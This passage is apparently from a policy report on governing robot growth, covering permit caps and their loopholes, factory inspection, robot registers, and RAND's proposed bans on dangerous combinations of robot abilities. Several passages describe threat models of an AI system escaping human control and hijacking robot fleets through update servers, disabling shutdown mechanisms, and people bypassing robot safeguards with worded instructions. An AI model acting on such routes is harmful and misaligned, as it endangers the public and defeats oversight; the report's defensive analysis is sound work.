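Even with a good definition, a firm could stay within its quota while increasing the physical work its machines can do, most simply by buying fewer, stronger machines. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary robot costs $100,000 and a machine that does twice as much work costs $250,000. If no permits were required, a firm would buy two ordinary robots for $200,000. If each machine also needs a $200,000 permit, the two ordinary robots cost $600,000 and the stronger machine costs $450,000. The permit price would therefore push manufacturers towards more powerful designs. If every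 firm switched, 80 million permits would cover machines that do the work of 160 million ordinary robots.

Owners could also get round the count by buying machine tools that load themselves. Suppose a workshop uses 100 humanoids to load and unload 100 computer-controlled lathes. If the owner replaces the lathes with self-feeding models and keeps ten humanoids to move parts between them, output stays the same, the robot count falls by 90 per cent, and the owner can sell 90 permits for $18 million or use them elsewhere. A self-feeding lathe bolted to the floor would probably count as industrial machinery, which the US import investigation lists separately from robots.

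A firm could also get more work out of each robot. Running a robot 22 hours a day instead of one eight-hour shift nearly triples its output, and better software could add more.

For chips, the scenario avoids this problem by measuring computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as powerful uses twice as much of the allowance. Regulators could try to define a standard robot in the same way and require two permits for a machine that did the work of two. This would be harder than for chips, which can be compared by calculations per second. Officials would have to weigh a robot's strength against its speed, reach and dexterity, and a machine that scored badly at factory work might still be good at fighting. A limit on each zone's electricity use would be a cruder check, but operators couldn't evade it by relabelling machines.

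### Inspecting the zones

The zones would close some of these loopholes, because an inspector inside one can check the lathes as well as the robots. The zones would also create a tripwire that doesn't depend on counting robots, since any AI-run factory outside a zone would be a breach. A large plant is also hard to hide.

It is hard to decide when a factory counts as AI-run. In the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes, AI systems direct human workers instead of robots. If such workplaces count as AI-run, much of the economy would have to move into the zones. If they don't, a lot of growth would happen without inspection.

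Plan A bases its approach to inspection on data centres. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so the two countries would post auditors there. The countries would also trace existing chips through sales records and send all the chips to licensed sites. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Guards at each site would search people for storage devices, and network connections would be so slow that smuggling out an AI model over them would take decades.

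Lorries have to bring materials into a factory and take products away, so it can't be sealed, but inspectors could compare what goes in with what comes out. If a plant received 30 million precision gears, used 30 in each humanoid and declared 900,000 finished robots, gears for another 100,000 would be unaccounted for. This works for known plants, but small workshops can build some kinds of robot, as Ukraine's drone makers showed. If inspectors missed 1.5 per cent of robots, the same share as for chips, the United States alone could have 1.2 million robots outside the system in 2032.

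Firms would have a strong motive to hide robots, since each one hidden saves them $200,000. If inspectors found one hidden robot in ten, the fine for each robot found would have to exceed $2 million to make hiding them unprofitable.

### Dividing the robots between countries

Limiting every country to the same growth rate preserves the ratio between their stocks, so the starting shares matter a lot. Suppose China began with 4 million robots and the United States with 1 million, and both quadrupled their stocks every year. After four years China would still have four times as many, but its lead would have grown from 3 million robots to 768 million.

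No rule for setting those shares is obviously fair. Basing them on existing stocks would favour China, which is ahead in robots, and would encourage every country to build as many as it could before the count. Basing them on population would also favour China, giving it about four times the US allowance. Equal national shares would suit the United States, but China would then have only a quarter as many robots per person as the US. Other countries would want a share too. Plan A offers them a limited say, along with data centres on their territory and part of the wealth that AI creates.

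Job losses would complicate the bargaining. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have a job by 2036–37. Well before then, workers might press for a low cap and investors for a high one, and an American government might want limits before China saw any need for them. Negotiators could leave robots out of the first agreement and return to them a year or two later, which would make the first agreement easier to reach but give each country time to improve its starting position.

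### Punishing a cheat

A government can fine a firm or seize its robots, but no court can do that to the United States or China. Plan A instead relies mainly on each country's ability to destroy the other's computing power. It also provides for bombing robots, or making them destroy themselves, if the deal breaks down. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute before one side resorts to destruction. The lack of a procedure would be especially dangerous in disputes over robots, because the two governments could honestly disagree about whether a self-feeding lathe needed a permit.

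The threat would also weaken as people came to depend on the machines. A government could scrap a few million factory robots in the early 2030s without serious harm to its people, but once robots were growing the food and most people no longer had jobs, destroying the robots would harm the population as much as the offending government. A hacker or a hostile AI system might also set off the self-destruct mechanisms, or disable them shortly before they were needed.

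### Whether governments could run such a scheme

Even if inspectors could check everything, governments might be unable to administer the scheme or unwilling to stay in it. Dave Friedman makes this case against Plan A as a whole in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule, Friedman argues, but it can't give that country a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Even with inspections, each side would have to trust the other's first declaration of what it owns, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the bodies that settle disputes, and the other's promise not to use inspections for spying.

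Friedman also argues that state capacity varies by task. China is good at directing firms and mobilising industry, but poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of work linked to its military. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but can't direct firms as quickly. Plan A in effect treats each country as having the strengths of both. Hiring outside experts would fill gaps in a regulator's knowledge, but wouldn't give it the legal authority to act on their findings.

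Friedman writes about chips and data centres, but a robot cap would add to the administrative work. Officials would have to classify machines, run auctions, inspect factories and hear appeals. If one permit in a thousand led to a dispute, a cap of 80 million robots would produce 80,000 cases. But American states already register far more than 80 million cars and lorries. Drivers have a reason to comply, because the police can see their number plates on public roads, whereas a robot may never leave its factory. Even so, counting robots inside one country looks manageable. Friedman's objection applies much more strongly to letting a rival country's inspectors into factories that may also supply the army.

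Alexander answers that Plan A should work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can, and that China might accept it because it is behind in the AI race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman replies that the concessions most likely to attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones the United States is least likely to make. Alexander also thinks the technology for monitoring data centres could be ready in one or two years, but Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track.

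According to Friedman, individual authors at the AI Futures Project give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and the group's analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The group asks critics to compare Plan A with other existing plans, most of which it thinks would fall apart if anyone tried to write a detailed story of how they succeed. The day after the release, Larsen (2026) acknowledged in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the group still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategies.

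A high chance of collapse is a particular problem for a cap that allows fourfold growth. If the deal failed in 2035, the race would resume with billions of robots ready to build chip factories and weapons. Safety research might have advanced enough by then to make up for this, but nobody can count on that. Friedman would prefer to start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

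### Limits on machines that copy themselves

A narrower rule could leave most robots alone and restrict only factories that build copies of themselves, since copying makes growth exponential. The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology, included an early version of this idea in voluntary guidelines for microscopic "replicators", first drafted in 1999. The guidelines would forbid any artificial replicator that could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could comply by making each machine depend on a fuel or ingredient that doesn't exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside.

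A 2026 declaration backed by Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would ban self-replicating AI. Like the Foresight guidelines, it has no legal force. An AI program can copy itself to another server in minutes without building anything. A ban that covered only this kind of replication would miss the growth in hard power that a robot cap is meant to slow, because an AI system could run a factory that builds more factories without ever copying its own code.

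Foresight's idea of a necessary ingredient could work for robot factories. A government could choose a component that every capable robot needs, such as its precision gears or its main chip, and allow only plants staffed by people to make it. Robots could do all the other work, but the supply of that part would limit how fast their numbers could grow. The table compares a supply sufficient for 20 million new robots a year with fourfold growth, starting from Plan A's US cap for 2032 and ignoring robots that wear out.

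| Year | Robots if the cap quadruples every year | Robots if parts allow 20 million more a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 80 million | 80 million |
| 2033 | 320 million | 100 million |
| 2034 | 1.28 billion | 120 million |
| 2035 | 5.12 billion | 140 million |

Inspectors could focus on the plants that made the part instead of having to judge whether a whole group of factories could copy itself. The rule also suggests a clear tripwire, which would go off if anyone made the part without human workers or built a capable robot without the part. Either event could happen before rapid growth began.

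The main weakness is that AI systems might design a robot that didn't need the part, and inspectors might not recognise the substitute. A company could also stockpile parts for years and then build many robots at once, so the government would have to limit stocks as well as production. The rule would also prevent most of the growth that attracts supporters to Plan A, under which there would be more than 36 times as many robots by 2035 if the fourfold cap continued.

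A government could first control the part, which requires inspectors at relatively few sites, and then allow faster growth under a cap once its officials have learned to count robots and settle disputes about them.

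## Robot registers and deployment reports

Any cap or tripwire on robots needs a reliable count, and the fullest one today comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association that has compiled robot statistics for three decades. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before, which brought the number in use to 5 million. China installed 354,000 of these and the United States about 38,500.

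### How the industry counts its robots

According to Müller (2025) in *World Robotics 2025*, most large manufacturers tell the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) how many robots they installed, broken down by country, industry and task. IFR members must report, while other firms can choose whether to. The IFR uses figures from national trade associations to check the manufacturers' numbers and fill gaps. These checks don't include counting machines in factories.

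The 5 million figure is an estimate because the IFR doesn't know when factories scrap their robots. Outside Japan, it adds up the last twelve years' installations and assumes that every robot stays in service for exactly twelve years. A study in 2000 suggested that the average life might be closer to 15 years, which would add roughly half a million robots to the present total, but some new low-cost robots probably last less than five years.

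A regulator could allow for a 10 per cent error by setting the trigger a little lower, but the delay is a bigger problem. The IFR published its 2025 figures on 24 September 2026, so a robot installed in January 2025 took about 20 months to appear in them, longer than the 18-month response in the earlier illustration. The delay does little harm for industrial robots, whose stock grew by 9 per cent last year and would take about eight years to double at that pace. But it would make the figures useless as a warning about anything that doubles every six months.

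The IFR surveys service robots separately. Firms sold almost 250,000 professional ones in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of the IFR's announcement. Müller, Jurkat and colleagues (2025) explain in *World Robotics 2025*, the companion volume on service robots, that the survey leaves out military robots, self-driving cars and nearly all drones. Some other machines appear in both the industrial and the service statistics. If a factory mounts a robot arm on a mobile base, for example, the arm is counted in the former and the base in the latter.

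Neither survey records which software controls a robot or who can change it. The IFR collects its data to inform the robotics industry about markets. Its confidentiality rule would also be an obstacle, because the IFR withholds any figure that comes from fewer than four companies. It therefore merges a category with only two or three suppliers into a broader one, although these are the categories where one firm could most easily end up controlling most of the machines.

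### How many humanoids are there?

The IFR counted humanoids for the first time this year and found that firms sold about 7,000 in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Other estimates for 2025 are much higher. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia for more than 13,000 shipped, and Counterpoint Research reports 16,000 installed in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, puts production at more than 20,000, with only about a tenth in real-world use.

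Much of the gap comes from definitions. The IFR figure excludes consumer and military humanoids and any machine under 140 centimetres tall, although small models sell very well. The other figures variously cover shipments, installations and production, and a robot can sit in a warehouse between these stages. If a government had set a tripwire at 10,000 humanoids sold in a year, the other three figures would have triggered it, but the IFR's would not have.

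The estimates for the first half of 2026 are closer together but still far apart:

- about 19,100 worldwide, from Smart Analytics Global, as GDN Online (2026) reported
- more than 22,000 worldwide, from Counterpoint Research (2026)
- nearly 25,000 worldwide, from the research firm IDC, in IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026)
- more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, from a Chinese industry alliance, in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

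Analysts' counts differ even for the market leader, the Shanghai firm AGIBOT. Smart Analytics Global credits it with 8,400 humanoids in those six months, and Counterpoint credits it with 9,700.

They also disagree about growth, which affects where to put a trigger. IDC's figures imply that shipments doubled about every five months over the past year, while Smart Analytics Global's imply a little over six. If a response takes 18 months, the timing rule would put the trigger at about 8 per cent of the red line using IDC's figures and 14 per cent using Smart Analytics Global's. Counterpoint's latest count, in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), puts humanoid shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 so far this year.

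These numbers are still tiny beside 5 million industrial robots, so governments have time to agree on a definition before the count matters much.

### China's identity codes

China has gone furthest towards registering individual robots. In May 2026 a standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a national platform for tracking humanoids. *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (周, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, describes how the platform works. Each humanoid gets a permanent 29-character code, and every humanoid sold or used in China must be registered in the database. Repairers who replace a key part must get permission, link the code to the robot again and retest the robot. Before a robot is recycled, its data must be wiped and its links cancelled.

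The scheme is mainly about product safety. The committee's chairman, Xie Shaofeng, argued that without a trustworthy record, nobody can tell whether a user's mistake or a manufacturer's defect caused an accident.

By June more than 100 companies had assigned codes to over 28,000 robots. The platform's backers gave no compliance rate, and the shipment estimates are too uncertain to calculate one from. Based on those estimates, 28,000 could be anywhere from about two-thirds to all of the humanoids that Chinese firms had made since the start of 2025.

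On 6 November the ministry published draft rules that would extend the codes to all types of robot, with comments due by 5 December, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026). The code would have four parts: the manufacturer, a product description, a serial number and "other". The code follows a national standard that is still a draft. Such standards are voluntary, but this one would in practice bind firms once the ministry's rules referred to it.

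If the ministry adopts the rules, China could have a register covering hundreds of thousands of new robots a year. The code would identify a machine much as a chassis number identifies a car. The code wouldn't show which AI model runs the robot or who can update it, unless the ministry uses the "other" part for that information.

### Drone registration and Remote ID

The United States has registered small drones since December 2015. A federal court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year. An owner gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a name and address, pays $5, marks the registration number on the drone and renews the registration every three years. Commercial operators register each drone. Hobbyists need to register only if they fly a drone heavier than 250 grams, and one registration number covers every drone they own.

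The FAA's drone register held roughly 800,000 entries in 2025, but one hobbyist's entry may cover five drones or a drone that broke two years ago. The FAA therefore has to estimate how many drones there are, and it puts the recreational fleet alone at well over a million. A robot register that listed owners instead of machines would also fail to show how many machines there are.

Since March 2024 the FAA has also enforced a rule called Remote ID, which works like a number plate sent by radio. From take-off to shutdown, a drone broadcasts its identity, position, height and speed, and the position of its operator or take-off point. Anyone nearby can pick up the signal on a phone, but only officials can look up the owner. Drones without the equipment may fly only in approved areas.

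The FAA first proposed that drones should also send this information over the internet, which could have let it track them nationwide in real time. It dropped the idea after objections about privacy, cost and poor mobile coverage. Only receivers near the drone can pick up the broadcasts. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that state and local police knew little about Remote ID and that the FAA had given them few resources for using it. Compliance is also hard to measure, since an unregistered drone that broadcasts nothing leaves no record. A similar beacon on a factory robot would be even less useful, because the factory's walls would block much of the signal.

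### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Regulators can also require companies to report incidents instead of machines. Since June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and cars with advanced driver assistance. They must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Under the version in force from June 2025, companies must report serious crashes, such as those that kill somebody or set off an airbag, within five days, and less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly. NHTSA publishes the data and can open an investigation or seek a recall.

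The reports don't include the number of cars on the road or the distance they drove. If one company reports 50 crashes and another 10, the first company's cars may be more dangerous, or it may have a larger fleet. It may also know about more of its crashes, because a company whose cars send it data automatically will learn of crashes that a company without such data would miss. NHTSA warns against using the reports to compare companies.

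Companies have also filed late or misleading reports. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had already struck, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 fine to settle a criminal case over a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA began looking into why Tesla had filed many reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

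Cruise was caught because there was a victim, many witnesses and a video. A firm that understated the number of robots in its warehouse would leave much less evidence.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly set up an arms register in December 1991, after Iraq's large weapons purchases had helped it invade Kuwait. Each year governments report how many weapons they imported and exported in seven categories, such as battle tanks, warships and combat aircraft. The combat aircraft category now covers armed drones. Because both the seller and the buyer report a sale, anyone can check the two entries for a mismatch.

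Reporting is voluntary. More than 120 governments took part at its peak in the early 2000s, but the number has since often fallen below 70. China stopped reporting for about a decade in protest at US entries for arms sold to Taiwan.

The register also covers trade much better than it covers stocks. Governments may report their military holdings and what they buy from domestic factories, but many don't. A country that built a million armed robots at home could accurately report zero imports and exports. This gap would defeat a robot tripwire, because the countries most likely to build large robot armies are also the ones best able to make their own robots.

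### The European Parliament's register

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 for a resolution on civil law and robotics. It called for an EU-wide register of advanced robots, limited to categories where registration was necessary. It asked the European Commission to work out which robots to include and to consider whether a new agency for robotics and AI should run the register.

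The resolution had no legal force, because only the Commission can propose EU laws. Most of the public argument was about another passage, which suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing this idea in 2018. The Commission proposed neither the register of robots nor the agency.

The closest measure that followed is a database under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which covers certain high-risk AI systems. Providers enter each system once, however many machines it runs on, so the database can't be used to count machines. It also leaves out AI that is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a machine, as the AI in many factory robots would be. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

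*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing rules in the EU, the UK and the United States are insufficient for robots that run on advanced AI. It recommends compulsory testing and certification, and warns that the EU's AI Act and machinery rules already overlap in confusing ways. A separate robot register could add to the confusion unless it reused information that firms already have to file.

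### Equal stocks, unequal control

Suppose countries A and B each have a million robots. In A, one supplier can update 80 per cent of them over the internet. In B, twenty suppliers can each update 5 per cent. If both countries set a trigger at 2 million robots, they would look equally far from danger.

But in A, a rogue employee, hacker or AI system that gained control of the supplier's update servers could redirect 800,000 robots. Redirecting as many in B would require breaking into sixteen companies.

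A better measure would be the largest number of robots that any one party could command. A regulator would count the robots that each company, agency or AI developer could redirect within a day, without anyone else's approval, by sending new software or direct instructions. The highest count is 800,000 in A and 50,000 in B. A tripwire set at 200,000 would have been triggered long ago in A but would still be far from triggering in B.

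The regulator would need to examine AI developers as well as robot makers. Suppose twelve of B's suppliers switch to the same AI model, and the model's developer can change it without asking them. The developer can now command 600,000 robots. B's figure has risen twelvefold without anyone building a robot or any supplier gaining a customer. The totals for all the parties will add up to more than a million, because a supplier and the developer can both command the same robot. This double counting is not a problem, because only the largest total matters.

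A supplier has already changed the behaviour of many machines in this way. In January 2025 DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the drones flown in the United States, changed the maps in its US flight software. Where the software had previously blocked drones from entering certain restricted areas, it now only warned their pilots, but the FAA's register did not change.

Humanoids could be heading towards a similar concentration. According to Counterpoint, AGIBOT shipped 43 per cent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026 and Unitree 31 per cent. But each firm may be able to command far fewer robots than it sold, because many buyers are researchers who may write their own control software. No public statistics show how many do.

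### What a useful report would contain

A report that let regulators calculate this measure would need seven items.

| Item | What the regulator would need to know |
|---|---|
| Type | Size, strength, speed, how it moves, and whether it can assemble other robots |
| Number | How many are working, in storage, or scrapped since the last report |
| Place | The site for large fleets, or only the region for household robots |
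| Owner | The legal owner, the operator if different, and any parent company |
| Controlling model | The AI model and version, its developer, and whether it runs on the robot or in a data centre |
| Update channel | Everyone who can change the software or send instructions, and whose approval they need |
| Means of shutdown | Who can stop the robots, by what method, and when they last tested it |

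Suppliers and owners would each have to report, because they know different things. A supplier can see how many robots connect to its servers but may not know what they are doing, and the owner, who knows where the robots are, may not know who else can send them instructions.

Quarterly reports would be enough for slow changes such as purchases and scrapping. A change of control needs earlier notice because it can happen overnight. A regulator might require a company to give 30 days' warning before it put more than 10,000 robots under a new AI model or gave another company the power to update them. Small businesses could let the supplier report for them.

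Even an honest report would miss some people who could command a robot, because nobody can list everyone who might get past its safeguards. Perlo and colleagues describe research in which people bypassed the safeguards on AI-run robots by giving them carefully worded instructions.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A register of household robots could reveal who owns expensive machines, who needs care at home and when people move. Perlo and colleagues also point out that robots carry cameras and microphones into places fixed ones don't reach, and that a government with access to the data could follow people around the clock. A register doesn't need those recordings, and for household robots it doesn't need names. A supplier could report that it can update 40,000 robots in a region without identifying their owners.

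In 2022 a US federal appeals court rejected a drone racer's challenge to Remote ID. The racer had argued that broadcasting a pilot's location was an unreasonable search, but the court reasoned that drone pilots generally fly in the open, where others can see them. The court's reasoning would be much weaker for a robot inside someone's home.

Companies will object that a list of their robots, sites and AI models would show competitors how they work. They can already ask NHTSA to keep some details confidential under the crash-reporting order, and Tesla has had the descriptions of many crashes blacked out. A robot regulator could receive the full report and publish only totals. It should not copy the IFR's four-company rule, which would hide the most concentrated markets from the public. Instead, it could publish the largest number of robots under one party's command without naming the party,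 even if competitors could often guess which one it was.

The register would also be a target for hackers, because it would show them which supplier to attack and how owners planned to shut the robots down. Keeping the shutdown details in a separate system, or leaving them with the owners for inspectors to check on site, would reduce that risk.

### Military exemptions

Armed forces would almost certainly be exempt from a civilian register, as they are from the FAA's. The register would therefore omit the robots with the most hard power, and a government could easily hide others by transferring them to the army.

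A register could at least record transfers of civilian robots to military use. If an army bought 50,000 four-legged robots from a civilian manufacturer, their entries would change to "transferred to military use", and the regulator would know how many the army had bought even if it could not track them afterwards. These records would not include robots made in the army's own factories.

Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia, though rivals, exchanged data twice a year on the numbers and locations of their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, gave each one a unique identifier, and let inspectors check the data. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Armed robots would be harder to cover because they are smaller, cheaper and far more numerous than missiles.

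### Finding false reports

The simplest check is to compare reports from people with different interests. If a supplier says it sold a company 12,000 robots and the company declares 9,000, an inspector should ask about the other 3,000. The supplier's server logs provide another check, as long as the robots connect to its servers. Both checks fail if the supplier and owner are the same company, as when a firm builds robots for its own factories.

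Inspectors could also estimate how many robots are missing from the register. Suppose the register lists 900,000 robots. Inspectors visit workplaces chosen at random and find 2,000 robots, of which 1,800 are registered. If those 2,000 are a fair sample, the register covers 90 per cent of robots, and the total is about a million, give or take 15,000. Repeating this each year would produce a compliance rate, which the drone and humanoid schemes lack.

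Checking the register against a sample of inspections works well when owners forgot or didn't bother to register. It works badly when a company deliberately hides robots, because the company will also keep inspectors away from them, and the sample will then make the register look more complete than it is.

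## Bans on dangerous combinations of robot abilities

A register can show who is able to redirect a fleet of robots, but it doesn't limit what the robots could then do. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the robots' abilities as well. They fear that a single software update could make millions of ordinary robots serve an attacker, such as a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system that has escaped human control.

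The paper's most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the roads and railways. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of US container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow because robots might by then have replaced many of the people who know how to do the work. The paper leaves out robots that a country builds for war, so every machine in the scenario starts out as civilian.

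### Mobility, hands and onboard computing

Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A robot that lacks one of the three is less useful to an attacker. A robot vacuum cleaner can cross a room but has no hands to open a valve, and a factory arm that might open the valve can't travel to it. A humanoid that depends on a model in a data centre can reach the valve and open it, but it loses most of its intelligence if somebody cuts the connection.

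They don't propose banning this combination everywhere, because such robots would also be among the most useful. They would consider banning or strictly regulating it in sensitive places, and would ban armed versions in all civilian settings. The line has no trigger level or stated response, so it is closer to a red line than a tripwire. A government could make it a tripwire by deciding now what it would do when a company first put all three abilities into one robot.

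Bans are only one part of the top layer of a three-layer pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design. A robot that breaks down should go to a corner of the room or the side of the road and wait, and people should monitor the hazardous steps of its work. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, which includes manufacturer liability and compulsory standards as well as bans.

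The law's strictness should depend on both the robot and the place. A robot vacuum cleaner could work in almost any home, might need extra rules on a military base, and should never enter the Oval Office. Vermeer and colleagues also borrow the cybersecurity principle of least functionality. Manufacturers would leave out any sensor, joint or processor that the robot's job doesn't require, and have to justify each extra ability to a regulator.

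### Rules that an inspector could test

The paper lists sample rules but doesn't include inspection tests or the rules' drawbacks. For five of the rules, the table gives a possible test and the likely main drawback for the robot's user.

| Sample rule | Possible test | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Robots take software updates only by wire, at authorised charging stations | Offer a valid update by radio and check that the robot refuses it | Fleets must return to base, and urgent fixes wait until they do |
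| Robots have a receiver that makes them shut down safely | Send the signal to randomly chosen robots in the middle of different jobs | Extra hardware, and lost work after false alarms |
| Robots broadcast their position and status | Walk through a site with a receiver and look for silent robots | A cheap transmitter and some loss of privacy |
| Civilian robots carry no weapons | Look for gun mounts, firing circuits and targeting software | Almost nothing for most owners |
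| No fully autonomous production and delivery of hazardous materials | Withhold a person's approval and see whether work stops | Supervisors' wages, and some risk to the supervisors |

The wired-update rule would stop an attacker from reprogramming a robot in the street. It would do less against a malicious update from the manufacturer, because charging stations would probably get their updates from the manufacturer's servers. If an attacker controlled those servers and the robots docked every night, the attacker could take over the whole fleet within a day. A regulator could slow this down by letting at most 5 per cent of a fleet take an update each day. A malicious update would then need 20 days to reach every robot, and somebody might notice the first robots misbehaving. But the attacker could program the robots to behave normally until the whole fleet had the update, and genuine security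 fixes would also take 20 days to reach every robot.

A shutdown receiver must work even when an attacker controls the robot's main computer, so it needs its own circuit that can control the motors. Stopping can be dangerous, such as when the robot is lifting a patient. Vermeer and colleagues want a failing robot to avoid people first, then critical infrastructure, and then look for a safe place to stop. Anyone who stole the shutdown codes could halt every robot in a city. The sample rules would ban most wireless reception but require receivers for human control, keep-out signals and shutdown, and a hacker could try to break in through any of these.

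The beacon is cheap, but a hijacked robot could keep broadcasting that all was well. The weapons rule could also be evaded, since a robot with good hands can pick up a kitchen knife, and it doesn't define who counts as a civilian. The Policing Project wants a moratorium on police robots that use force, lethal or not, and warns that little now stops US police from deploying them. Silicon Valley Robotics' *The 5 Laws of Robotics* begins with the principle that robots should not kill, but accepts that the law might exempt armed forces and emergency services.

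A company could evade the hazardous-materials rule by splitting the work among three firms that each automate one stage. Inspectors would therefore have to follow the material from firm to firm. The rule would also keep people near some of the work they would most like robots to take over.

### General models already control robots

Two more sample rules concern AGI. One would keep it out of the software that controls mobile robots, drones and driverless cars. These machines would instead use narrow AI specialised for navigation and particular tasks. The other rule would forbid an AGI to write or load a robot's control software without human authorisation and supervision.

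Developers are already combining abilities that such bans would keep apart. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt to fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor, but no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

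General models are improving on real robots too. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra attempt 16 tasks with two-armed robots, 30 times each. It succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, and became the first AI to tie a knot in a rope and unfold a T-shirt in these tests (量子位, *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). The hardware doesn't have to be expensive. An OpenAI employee got GPT-6 Astra to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm (Williams, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026).

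On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this type. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets with 96 per cent success, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). DeepMind didn't publish the number of attempts. One model kept track of the job while another moved the robot's arms and hands.

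None of this clearly breaks a ban on AGI, because a company can argue that a model that can't load a washing machine isn't AGI. A rule would be easier to apply if it covered any model that can do jobs far outside the robot's declared purpose. An inspector could then ask a warehouse robot to play a tune on a toy piano. If it succeeded, that would show its controller wasn't narrow. Failure would prove little, because the manufacturer might have trained the robot to refuse, so the inspector would also need to examine the model itself.

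Even a narrow controller can receive instructions from a general model. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when controlling a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when supervising a pretrained controller. A robot built this way would comply with the rule's wording while a general model decided where it went and what it picked up. To close this gap, the rule would have to cover every model that can send the controller instructions.

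Remote control also weakens the limit on onboard computing. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* predicts that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot connected to the internet, although slow reasoning and network delays still hold them back. A general model could then control a robot with a weak onboard computer as easily as one with a powerful computer. People could still stop a remotely controlled robot by cutting its connection, which is a good reason to keep some limit on onboard computing. But that safeguard may not last, because one version of the model described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) already runs on the robot itself.

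A narrow-AI rule would deny users some of the best controllers available. General language models now rank first and second in the index of robot-control systems in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed only for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. Playground adds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. The rule would therefore harm users fairly little today and much more in a year or two, once companies had built their businesses around general models.

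The human-approval rule could become expensive sooner. If, to use invented figures, a model rewrote a robot's code 20 times a day and a careful review took 15 minutes, each robot would need five hours of an engineer's time every day, which might cost more than the labour it saved. Approving a whole set of permitted movements once would be cheaper, but the reviewer would have to foresee how a model might combine them. An inspector could test the rule by trying to load an unapproved program, then checking the log for approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the code.

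### One flaw, several robots

Published research gives some support to the fear that one attack could take control of many robots. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree and later simulated by Artificial Analysis. They found a flaw that could give an attacker within Bluetooth range full control of the G1, two other Unitree humanoids and two of its four-legged robots. They told the manufacturer before publishing. A later survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), cites an official vulnerability record that covers several Unitree product lines, and finds that security varies greatly between manufacturers.

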